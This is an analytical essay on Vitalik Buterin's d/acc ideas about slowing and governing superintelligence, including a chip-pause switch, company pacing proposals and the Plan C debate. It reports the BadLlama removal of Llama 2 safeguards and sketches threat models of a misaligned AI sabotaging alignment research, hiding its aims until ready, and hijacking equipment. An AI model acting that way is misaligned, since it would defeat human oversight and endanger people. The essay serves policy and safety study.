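Buterin's first answer was that defensive technology is worth building whether superintelligence is near or far. From January 2025 he also supported slowing AI down, and he proposed a way to switch off most of the world's AI chips for a year or two in an emergency. A pause that long would help defenders much more than the delays AI companies proposed in 2026, but governments would probably have to prepare it years in advance.

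### Five, fifty and five hundred years

Buterin acknowledged to 80,000 Hours in 2024 that his list of defensive technologies would matter enormously if strong AI was 50 years away, but that people could fairly ask what the point was if it was 5 years away. He gave some weight to 5 years, some to 50 and some to 500, so he wanted people to do some work for each case.

Uncertainty about how much time is left is a good reason to fund slow defenses. Suppose a ventilation program would halve the risk of catastrophe if there were fifty years to carry it out, but do nothing if there were five. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely and equally dangerous would still expect the program to remove a quarter of the total risk. But all of that benefit comes in the fifty-year case, so the argument doesn't help people who turn out to have five years.

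Buterin also replied that, even in the five-year case, work on fifty-year defenses shows how people could use a delay. He expected that even a laptop would eventually be able to run a superintelligence, so any restriction on AI would only postpone the problem. People could use the extra years to build stronger defenses and, he hoped, to merge humans with AI.

At the time, he thought the shortest timelines had become less likely. AI had seemed to improve less between March 2023 and March 2024 than in the year before, and he lowered his estimate of the chance of a terrible outcome, such as human extinction, from about 10% to 8% or 9%.

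In case timelines turned out to be short, Buterin saw merit in the British government's approach of learning to evaluate AI models before regulating them heavily. Acting too early makes enemies, and a government that prepares first may have more public support when it needs to do something drastic. This works only if a recognizable warning arrives in time, and he admitted that nobody knows whether one will.

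### Liability

In January 2025, Buterin wrote that the most compelling criticism of his original essay was the shortage of time. The essay had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He asked himself what regulation he would support in "the least convenient world", where AI is very dangerous and superintelligence might be five years away.

His first choice was liability, which makes people pay for harm they cause or fail to prevent. He would put it mainly on users, because they decide what to do with an AI. Users wouldn't want to pay for what an AI did on its own, so developers would have a reason to build tools that respond to their users. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold developers liable, along with companies that offer AI as a service.

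His most unusual suggestion is to extend liability to the owners and operators of any equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky had complained that nobody builds defenses in advance. This rule could give defenders more time by getting them to start earlier, because a hospital or a DNA-synthesis company that would have to pay after a hijacking has a reason to secure its machines before anyone is harmed. The rule would do little for clean air, because a school without filters hasn't lost control of any equipment and wouldn't have to pay when a virus spreads there.

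Liability is also weak against the largest disasters, since nobody can pay more than they own. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of letting an AI hijack its equipment and cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million. Liability therefore gives it a reason to spend only about a hundredth of what the protection is worth to everyone. If an AI took over completely, no court would be left to enforce liability.

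Liability does less to support the assumption that a capable rival stays near the frontier. Buterin likes user liability partly because it gives developers less reason to keep their models closed or to shut out whole regions of the world, so it at least doesn't widen the gap between the leader and its rivals. But he concedes that it doesn't bind militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligence.

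### A switch for the world's AI chips

If liability turned out to be too weak, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. He suggests building a secure module into new industrial AI chips that would let them keep running only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any of the three refused to sign, every chip with the module would stop.

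The signatures would not name particular devices, so the three bodies could not keep one country's data centers running while shutting down another's. Buterin hopes this would prevent the usual military exemption. The scheme would exclude consumer hardware, which is one reason he doesn't aim for a 100% cut. He also thinks the switch would do developers little harm until someone used it.

Defensive accelerationism is supposed to avoid giving central authorities more power, but a body that could shut down the world's data centers would have a lot of it. Buterin's design limits how the three bodies could use that power, since they could not favor an ally or switch off a laptop. The power to stop everyone is also much narrower than the power to run the only superintelligence. A body could still threaten to withhold its signature to win concessions on something else, and the switch would stop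 defenders' AI along with everyone else's.

The scheme also needs the cooperation of every country that makes or owns many AI chips. Buterin answers that it would limit everyone on equal terms. He contrasts it with a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks that proposal could combine the dangers of an arms race with those of centralized power.

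Equal limits may be easier to agree on, but they would not make developers equally powerful. If every developer lost 99% of its chips, a company with ten times as many as its rival would still have ten times as many. A pause would therefore help keep rivals close mainly by stopping the gap from growing, so it would have to begin before the leader was far ahead.

The pause would also reward cheating. After a 99% cut in computing power, everyone who obeyed would share 1% of the world's original total. A government that secretly kept another 2% running would have twice as much as everyone else combined, so the pause could create the leader it was meant to prevent. Buterin proposes random inspections, which would have to detect quite small hidden stocks.

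Chips already in use are another difficulty because they lack the module. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued and every new chip had the module from a certain day, chips without it would make up 30% of the total after one year, 9% after two and less than 1% after four. Preparing a 90% cut would therefore take about two years, and a 99% cut almost four. In a world with five years left, governments would have to agree on the full scheme within about a year. Inspectors could shut down older chips sooner if governments knew where they were, and Buterin cites existing proposals to register AI hardware and verify its location.

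### If progress comes from software

Buterin describes both liability and the pause as "only temporary stopgaps". He reasons that if a supercomputer can do something today, a laptop will probably be able to do it in about five years.

His estimate also gives a rough idea of how long a cut in compute would hold AI back. If the supercomputer has a million times the laptop's computing power, closing that gap in five years takes about 20 doublings, or one every three months, from better software and better chips together. Making up for the loss of 90% of chips takes 3.3 doublings, and 99% takes 6.6. At this pace, AI would be back at its old level after 10 to 20 months, which is close to the one to two years Buterin wants the pause to last.

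A software-only intelligence explosion could make the doublings much faster. The table shows what would happen if progress continued at full speed during the pause.

| Time for each doubling | 90% cut made up after | 99% cut made up after | Supercomputer's task reaches laptops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 months | 20 months | 5 years |
| 1 month | 3 months | 7 months | 20 months |
| 1 week | 3 weeks | 7 weeks | 5 months |

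A hardware pause would probably slow software progress, because automated researchers and their experiments both run on chips. If AI did all the research and progress were proportional to research effort, a 90% cut in computing power would make progress ten times slower. Software that had been doubling every month would then double only about twice in a two-year pause, not enough to make up for the missing chips. A hardware pause is therefore more useful against a software explosion than it first appears, provided that the explosion needs a lot of hardware.

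The pause might not prevent the dangerous research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware could do the work of 20 million researchers. By that estimate, after a 99% cut it could still do the work of 200,000, far more than any AI company employs today. If Byrnes is right that someone could discover a simple algorithm that needs very little hardware, the research could take place on computers that the pause exempts.

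A late pause also can't undo discoveries. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that software becomes about 500 times as efficient in 17 months. If governments then switched off 99% of chips, the remaining 1% could do about five times as much as all the chips could at the start. Buterin argues that a cut of this size could still decide a fast-moving battle between humans and a runaway AI. That is plausible if the AI needs data centers to fight, but it assumes that people notice the danger while they can still switch off the chips.

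A pause would particularly help the physical defenses that are built too slowly to keep up with a software explosion, because electricians and factories would keep working. Two years would be enough for an emergency program of air filters, though not for replacing old cryptography everywhere. Buterin also expects people to work much harder, and writes that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacency.

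Reassigning workers could speed up some defenses a hundredfold. If 1% of heating and air-conditioning workers now spent their time on filters, assigning all of them to the job would get a hundred years of work done in one. But adding workers can't speed up construction a hundredfold for a chip factory that takes four years to build.

### Buterin on speed in 2025 and 2026

By July 2025, Buterin thought the least intrusive and most robust way to slow risky AI was probably a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Governments could verify such a treaty with much of the same secure hardware that defenders need, so work on defense would help the treaty and vice versa. He wrote that armed forces and their partners must not be exempt, because AI progress that continued only in the military might be even more dangerous.

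He also said he expected superhuman AI later than 2027. The length of tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every seven months, and he noted that if this continued, AI could work alone for the equivalent of a whole human career by the mid-2030s. Progress has since been faster. If the limit was about two hours in mid-2025, AI would reach an 80,000-hour career in 2034 with a seven-month doubling time, but in 2029 with the three-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use.

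In July 2026, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Two days later, Buterin said on X that he didn't know who was right, people who expect superintelligence before 2040 or people who see AI as one more ordinary technology. RT en Español's *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios ante el avance* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster, reports that he was open to slowing or pausing AI if circumstances justified it, but worried about proposals that would leave a few governments or large companies in control. He favored open-source software, formal verification and other defenses that would be useful however AI develops.

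His new suggestion was to agree in advance on signs that AI is becoming too dangerous, such as a severe economic crisis or a large-scale security threat. People who disagree about the future could still agree on what would change their minds, and a government would then find it harder to explain away a warning. But economic damage may be a late sign. If AI improves much faster than companies adopt it, as Scott Alexander expects, superintelligence could exist before unemployment rises much. A misaligned AI could also avoid causing visible trouble until it was ready to act.

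In another post on X, which CoinDesk quoted, Buterin said that both Ethereum and his view of how to develop AI were about choosing a good direction instead of "undifferentiated acceleration". By November 2026, he was writing that some people think superintelligent AI capable of destroying the world may be less than three years away, compared with the five years he had considered in 2025. He did not endorse that view, and said that anyone with more than medium confidence about where AI is heading was "totally crazy".

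### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

AI companies began to propose delays of their own that autumn. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. Parekh (2026) reported in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had argued two days earlier against slowing down. The American and Chinese governments did not get involved.

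Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. In November he instead proposed requiring any company that develops a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait.

The waiting period would slow the feedback loop behind a software explosion by adding time between generations of AI. If each generation takes three months to train, a three-month wait could reduce the number of generations per year from four to two. But a company could keep doing research with its older models during the wait, so the overall delay might be much smaller.

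Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate this delay. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with a lot of uncertainty, and Lifland generously assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would postpone the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout takeoff. Delaying a single training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days.

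Two to five months would let many more organizations finish repairing their software. That would also be enough time to hand out some masks and portable filters, but not to refit many buildings.

Amodei's wait has an advantage for defenders over Buterin's pause. The wait would stop a company from using its new model to build a better one, but would not stop a hospital or a browser maker from using that model to find flaws. Developers could give the model to selected defenders first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. If the model were misaligned, though, defenders would be relying on the AI they needed protection from.

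If only American companies had to wait, a delay of three and a half to five months could use up much of their lead over Chinese developers, who are three to eight months behind on public tests. A smaller lead would help satisfy d/acc's assumption about rivals, but Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, so he has a reason to keep the wait short.

Lifland argues that reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland also sees promise in limiting the compute that companies may use for AI research. Unlike Buterin's pause,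 such a limit would leave chips available for defensive work.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on November 30. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise the limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. In principle, this would cover progress from software alone, which a limit on chips could miss.

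But it requires a reliable measure of capability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and Mowshowitz notes that the company published figures for its own models over time. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought limiting perplexity would push companies toward other training methods, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

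In his January 2025 essay, Buterin found a similar weakness in SB-1047, a proposed California law that applied mainly to models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon after the proposal, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Newer models such as OpenAI's o1 were also shifting costs from training toward running the model. Buterin preferred to regulate hardware because he expected AI to keep depending on it even as methods changed.

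Altman and Brockman's limits have no fixed length, so they could suit slow defenses better than a 90-day wait. If a company had to show that hospitals and power grids could withstand its next model, the delay would last until their owners had prepared them. But "adequate safeguards" could also mean only safeguards on the model itself, which a company might finish long before hospitals and power grids were ready.

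## Is it safer to spread powerful AI or to let a careful developer lead?

Spreading powerful AI is safer if the main danger is the leading developer's own AI, while letting a careful developer lead is safer if the main danger is criminals or less careful rivals. Measures against one of these dangers tend to make the other worse. Buterin would rather spread the technology, but Scott Alexander prefers to have careful companies in front if nobody can stop the race. The two argued about this publicly in November 2026.

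### Keeping the world multipolar on purpose

Buterin disagrees with the many people in AI safety who see a large lead for a well-meaning developer as a safety margin. In his July 2025 response to *AI 2027*, he called such a lead a source of risk, because nobody could resist the leading AI if it turned out to be misaligned. He therefore objects to the idea that American companies must race to beat China, and to the common advice that well-meaning people should join a leading company to help it win faster. He also expects political pressure to tie the winner closely to the military, which he thinks would make many alignment methods less likely to work.

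Buterin worries even about the ending of *AI 2027* in which humanity survives. In that ending, the United States slows down in time to make its AI's reasoning understandable to humans, but everyone's survival then depends on one superintelligent mind staying aligned. He doesn't see how humanity would get out of that position.

He supports Public AI, an initiative to provide AI as a public service, partly so that the people who run infrastructure have the tools to respond quickly. Two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing center released a model of this kind, Apertus, in 2025. It was far less capable than the leading models, so it could help a hospital with everyday work but could not rival the leader. Public AI would need much more compute to compete at that level.

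Buterin supports open-weight models, but he would "definitely not" call faster frontier progress good just because it is open source. Publishing a model a few months behind the frontier narrows the gap between the leader and everyone else, but publishing a discovery that every developer can use, including the leader, may leave the gap unchanged and bring superintelligence closer.

In December 2025, Buterin extended the argument beyond AI in an essay called *Balance of Power*. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, he named three centers of power: the state, corporations and uncontrolled civil society. People value the progress that all three bring but fear any of them becoming too strong. Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* reports that he thinks economies of scale now outpace the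 forces that used to keep large organizations in check. He proposed two remedies:

- **Mandatory diffusion** means rules that make technology spread faster than its owners would like. A ban on non-compete agreements has this effect, because employees who change companies take their knowledge with them.
- **Adversarial interoperability** means building a product that works with a company's product without the company's permission, as an ad blocker does with a website.

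Distillation resembles adversarial interoperability, because a developer that is behind learns from a rival's model without permission. In his November 2026 essay, Buterin sympathizes with open-weight developers in China and elsewhere, and finds it hard to take seriously the people who call them "distillation attackers".

Mandatory diffusion could also slow the frontier, since a company that has to share its discoveries gains less from making them first. That is an advantage for someone who wants superintelligence to arrive later. But a rule with a fixed delay would weaken as progress sped up. Suppose the law required companies to publish each model six months after training it. The published model would be a quarter as capable as the newest one if capability doubled every three months, but only 1/64 as capable if it doubled every month. The rule would also have to cover unreleased models,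 or companies could avoid it by keeping their best AI for themselves.

The computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam is less worried about whether a balance can last. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that frontier AI has no natural monopoly, that concentrated power is the greatest risk, and that defending critical infrastructure requires broad access to AI. The leading companies score close together on public tests, which supports his first point. But they have stayed close while humans did most of the research, which is little evidence that they would stay close once AI did it.

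### Plan C

The dispute with Buterin began on October 31, 2026, when Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, divided plans for surviving superintelligence into two kinds. Plan A is a global pause on AI development, hopefully lasting decades, in which people would work on alignment or on making humans more intelligent. Plan C is for a world that fails to agree on a pause and keeps racing. It goes as follows:

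1. Companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as they can of companies that don't.
2. When their AI is on the brink of superintelligence, the careful companies pause together.
3. They "burn the lead", meaning that they spend the time they have gained on alignment research.
4. At the last moment before a less careful rival would overtake them, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned.

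They wait until step 2 to pause because they want very advanced AI to help with their safety research. If that AI made the research ten times as fast, a two-month lead would allow as much work as 20 months at the old pace. But people would still have to check the results at human speed, and a misaligned AI might sabotage research meant to expose it. Alexander calls the plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one if nobody can get a global pause in time.

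How long the pause can last depends on who joins. Alexander's examples are one careful company with a six-month lead and two careful companies with a joint lead of two months. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic alone to have less than a month. Kokotajlo expected making an AI safe to take more than three months, so Anthropic alone would run out of time. If all the leading American companies joined, their lead would be the three to eight months by which Chinese developers trail on public tests, or somewhat more if the American companies' unreleased models are further ahead. A larger group has more time but is harder to bring together.

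The companies would also need to know how far behind their rivals are. If they thought they had three months when they had only one, a less careful company would reach superintelligence while they were still testing. If they made the opposite mistake, they would release a dangerous AI two months earlier than they had to.

Plan C doesn't leave one developer far ahead for long, since the careful companies use up their lead before they release anything. This technically satisfies d/acc's assumption that rivals stay close to the frontier, but the rivals who catch up are those who worried least about alignment. If the careful companies' AI turned out to be misaligned too, their rivals' AI would be a poor choice to defend humanity against it.

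### The argument over stopping alone

Alexander wrote the essay mainly against an idea he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". On this view, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop developing AI even if its competitors won't, its employees should quit, and countries should restrict AI even if others keep racing. Alexander objects that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race continues, and that it would remove the most careful people and companies from the race.

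Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagrees with Alexander's essay but accepts what he considers its strongest point. He agrees that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so in many of the futures where humanity survives, somebody carries out Plan C well. He doubts that SURA does Plan C much harm, and he expects, though he isn't sure, that reasonable versions of SURA would help on balance.

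In his November 28 reply, Buterin compares Plan C with the views of an American entrepreneur who openly wants the United States to dominate AI. He writes that Alexander's version is more thoughtful, but that both come down to well-meaning people racing to build a dangerous technology before less trustworthy people can.

Buterin's main objection draws on a 2010s essay in which Alexander distinguished weapons that work equally well for everyone, such as violence, from weapons that work better for people who are right, such as honest debate. Alexander argued that people who rely on the first kind can only win by luck. Buterin thinks Plan C is of the first kind, since any company that believes in its own good intentions can follow it. He blames a change in the Bay Area's AI scene from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. He seems to mean that people there used to look for rules that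 everyone could accept, and now look for ways to help the right group win.

EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports Buterin's view that if several companies followed Plan C at once, each might treat its competitors' faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat, even if all of them claimed to be protecting the public. The pressure to stay ahead would reward companies for keeping secrets and trusting fewer and fewer others. This would undermine step 2, in which the careful companies have to trust each other enough to pause.

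EconoTimes describes a version of Plan C in which the leader also pushes for a worldwide halt. Alexander's definition doesn't include that step. In his version, the less careful companies keep racing, so the careful ones have only a few months.

Buterin also thinks it would be unfair for a small group in one country to decide who gets second-class treatment in the new world. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his complaint that plans to share the wealth from AI would mainly benefit citizens of the company's own country, leaving most people elsewhere with no legal claim to it. This objection would hold even if the AI were perfectly aligned, because the AI could be aligned with people who don't care much about foreigners.

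Alexander answered on X within a few days, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of his reply. He repeated that his first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. He accepted that they might fail to agree. But he wrote that trying hard to strike a fair bargain and failing doesn't mean the better side should surrender. He opposes war, for example, but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army.

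Ben Pace thought other comparisons fit better. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a second group plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asked whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the second group or arrest it too.

The comparisons differ because Pace imagines a government that is still strong enough to stop both sides, while nobody can simply order both armies out of Ukraine. The better side is also more dangerous in the AI case, because a careful company's superintelligence might kill everyone, a risk that a Ukrainian victory wouldn't carry.

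Suppose a less careful company's superintelligence has a 60% chance of killing everyone, a careful company's has a 30% chance, and a global pause would reduce the risk to 5%. Suppose also that the careful company wins the race if it continues, and that if it stops, either a global pause follows or the less careful company wins. Stopping is then safer only if it has more than about a 55% chance of leading to a pause. That threshold falls to about 18% if the careful company's AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and to about 27% if the risk stays at 30% but the careful company has only an even chance of winning the race. Plan C therefore looks best to people who think careful developers are much safer than careless ones and are likely to stay ahead.

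A company could also pause temporarily. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that it stop making its AI more capable, move staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody else pauses. A one-month trial would shorten its lead by at most a month. Alexander prefers agreements in which each company pauses if the others do. Irving replies that these aren't always easier to get, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies rarely do. Step 4 of Plan C requires the same kind of judgment.

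EconoTimes reports that Buterin treats SURA as one of several options for workers who think frontier AI is too dangerous. They could also leave quietly or work only on projects that benefit society. His d/acc approach requires enough capable people outside the leading companies to build defenses, but it doesn't require everyone to stop working on frontier AI.

### What a lead can pay for

A lead gives a careful developer time for safety work. A company with a three-month lead could spend two months testing a model and still be ahead.

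A lead can also give defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which put them about five months ahead of anyone relying on open-weight models. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers would have started searching for the same software flaws on the same day as defenders. Many organizations are slow to install patches, so many systems would have been exposed even if defenders had found every flaw first.

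In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this kind of head start an "adaptation buffer". The buffer is the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in frontier AI and becoming widely available. Toner argues that governments can't keep such abilities rare forever, because the cost of building an AI with any given ability falls quickly, and that trying to do so would require intrusive control over computing. She would rather use the buffer to prepare society for when everyone has the ability.

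Toner's proposal resembles d/acc in relying on defense and accepting that the technology will spread. But the buffer exists only because followers lag behind the leader, and the same lag leaves outsiders weaker if the leader's own AI is misaligned. The two assumptions behind d/acc therefore support opposite conclusions about whether the lag is desirable.

The table compares the two policies by where the danger comes from.

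| Source of danger | Long lead for a careful developer | Wide release of the best AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Defenders can repair software first | Attackers and defenders start together |
| A less careful developer's misaligned AI | The careful developer has time to align an AI that can oppose it | More defenders have strong AI, but so does the less careful developer |
| The careful developer's own misaligned AI | Nobody else has comparable AI | Outsiders have a better chance of resisting |
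| The developer's leaders or government seizing power | Easier | Harder |

A lead in AI can help defend against outside attackers, as it did when Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography in December 2026. The companies could warn the government and withhold their methods because few others, if any, had AI that could find the same weaknesses. Mowshowitz notes that Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined them in urging a rapid move to new cryptography. If every criminal had been able to run the same AI, the warning might have come after the first thefts. But the same secrecy would help a misaligned AI inside one of these companies, since outsiders would have no model good enough to discover what it knew.

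A compromise is to release AI in stages. A developer could give a new model to defenders first, then sell supervised access, and publish the weights once most of the repairs were done. Toner's buffer would protect against criminals, and independent organizations would eventually get the model. This policy seems sensible at the present pace of AI progress. It would work much less well in a software-only intelligence explosion, because the model would be too outdated to compete with the leader's long before the repairs were finished.

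Staged release also requires someone to choose which defenders get access first. A developer will probably start with companies that maintain widely used software, which is efficient because one repair can protect millions of people. But foreign governments and the developer's competitors may get access late, even though they are the most likely to resist if the developer itself becomes the threat.

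### What wide release makes possible

A company that sells access to its AI can watch for misuse, refuse requests and ban users. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this when people run the model on their own computers, and it can't recall the model if someone discovers a new danger.

Users can also remove a model's safeguards. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) spent less than $200 to undo the training Meta had used to make a version of Llama 2 refuse harmful requests. The model kept its general abilities. The weak safeguards of GLM-5.3 suggest that the problem persists.

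Developers may be able to build more durable safeguards by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text related to biological weapons. The model then resisted attempts to teach it the missing knowledge, even after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. But it could still use dangerous information included in a prompt. Filtering is probably less useful for hacking, because an AI that is good at repairing software needs to understand how software fails.

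Making a powerful AI model available to everyone can be far more dangerous than making it available to a few companies, even if almost everyone is harmless. If ten organizations can run an AI capable of causing a catastrophe, and each has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is about 1%. If a million people can run it, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it, that chance rises to about 63%.

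The best argument against wide release is that ten organizations in several countries could check one another's power without giving the same AI to a million strangers. This argument requires little trust in the leading company. Buterin's case for a balance of power supports having several strong, independent developers more clearly than it supports publishing every model.

But open weights have political advantages that a small group of developers can't match. A government that relies on foreign companies for its AI can lose access in a dispute, possibly just when it needs to defend itself. Weights it has already downloaded will keep working.

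### Protecting targets or stopping attackers

The argument about misuse assumes that any attempted attack will succeed. Buterin wants to make attacks less likely to succeed. In his July 2025 essay, he prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to defenses that "hunt down all the wolves". The first kind, such as clean air, secure software and vaccines, protects the targets whoever the attacker is. The second kind, such as surveillance and restrictions on AI, is meant to find or stop the attackers.

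In the example with a million users, a defense that stops 99 of every 100 attacks would reduce the annual risk from 63% to about 1%, the same as with ten users and no defense. Better defenses make wide release safer. They also make a long lead less necessary, because the leader has less damage to prevent.

Hunting attackers requires someone with enough power to watch everyone. Buterin refers to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that technology may eventually make civilization so easy to destroy that only extraordinary measures, such as universal surveillance and effective global government, could protect it. Buterin answers that this approach can't work in a world without a dominant power, because each country would see the others' surveillance and weapons as a threat. A misaligned AI could also take over such a system and use it for an attack, which would be harder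 to do with purely defensive technology such as air filters.

His preference for defenses makes sense wherever good defenses exist. It fails for attacks that nobody knows how to block, and with a million potential attackers, even one such attack could be disastrous. D/acc is compatible with some restrictions, though. For example, a DNA-synthesis company can stop attackers by checking its orders for dangerous viruses, without monitoring the whole population.

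Under Plan C, even if the careful companies align a superintelligence, a less careful rival may release a misaligned one a few weeks later. In those weeks, the aligned AI could repair a lot of software, but it couldn't fit air filters in most of the world's buildings. If physical defenses weren't already in place, it might have to stop the rival instead, by sabotage or with a government's help. According to CA23, Anthropic's actual strategy ends in such a gamble, a "pivotal act". A company that could stop every rival would be the dominant power that Buterin fears. Building defenses early would make Plan C less dangerous, because its winner would have less reason to take control of everyone else.

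### One project or many

Tom Davidson makes a similar point about proposals to merge AI development into one project. Much of the case for centralization rests on the fear that any one of several projects could cause a catastrophe. That case is weaker if defenses can contain the damage from a single project.

Forethought had examined such a merger in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), using AGI to mean artificial general intelligence. A single project would end the race among Western companies, but it might intensify the race with China. Its effect on security is also unclear, because one project would have fewer places to protect and could get more government help, but would be a more attractive target for spies. It would more predictably concentrate power, because it would remove the competitors that now limit what any one company can do. Mostly for this reason, Forethought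 tentatively concluded that centralizing would be a mistake.

The analysis favors Buterin over anyone who wants a monopoly, but it doesn't rule out Alexander's Plan C, which can include several companies. They could remain separate if they managed to pause together. The plan would become much more like a single project if the companies merged or if only one had a meaningful lead.

Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that building a single AI hegemon is a bad idea, but he thinks the most powerful AIs must be aligned, whatever defenses people build. Buterin also supports alignment work, so they disagree mainly about what could save humanity if that work fails. Buterin hopes that other actors with good defenses could still resist, while Kokotajlo expects them to lose eventually to a much stronger AI. Kokotajlo therefore values a balance of power mostly because it makes it more likely that some of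 the strongest AIs are aligned and that no small group controls them all.

Buterin has also considered what he would do if he were more worried about superintelligence and more opposed to open weights. EconoTimes reports that he suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights among several jurisdictions so that no single organization could easily control all of them. This would share power over one AI without giving everyone a copy.

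Suppose three countries each hold an essential third of a model, and each has a 10% chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to misuse the model. If these chances are independent, there is only a 0.1% chance that all three fall, but a 27% chance that at least one does. A single hostile country could shut the model down for everyone. That risk might be acceptable for an experimental superintelligence, but not for an AI that runs hospitals.

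Dividing the weights protects against theft and against one government seizing the model. It offers less protection against the model itself, which could still give harmful advice or persuade people in all three countries to trust it. The countries would also have to make sure the developer hadn't kept a complete copy after training. They would need to build the system for dividing the weights before the model existed, since a company that already had a superintelligence would have little reason to give two-thirds of it away.
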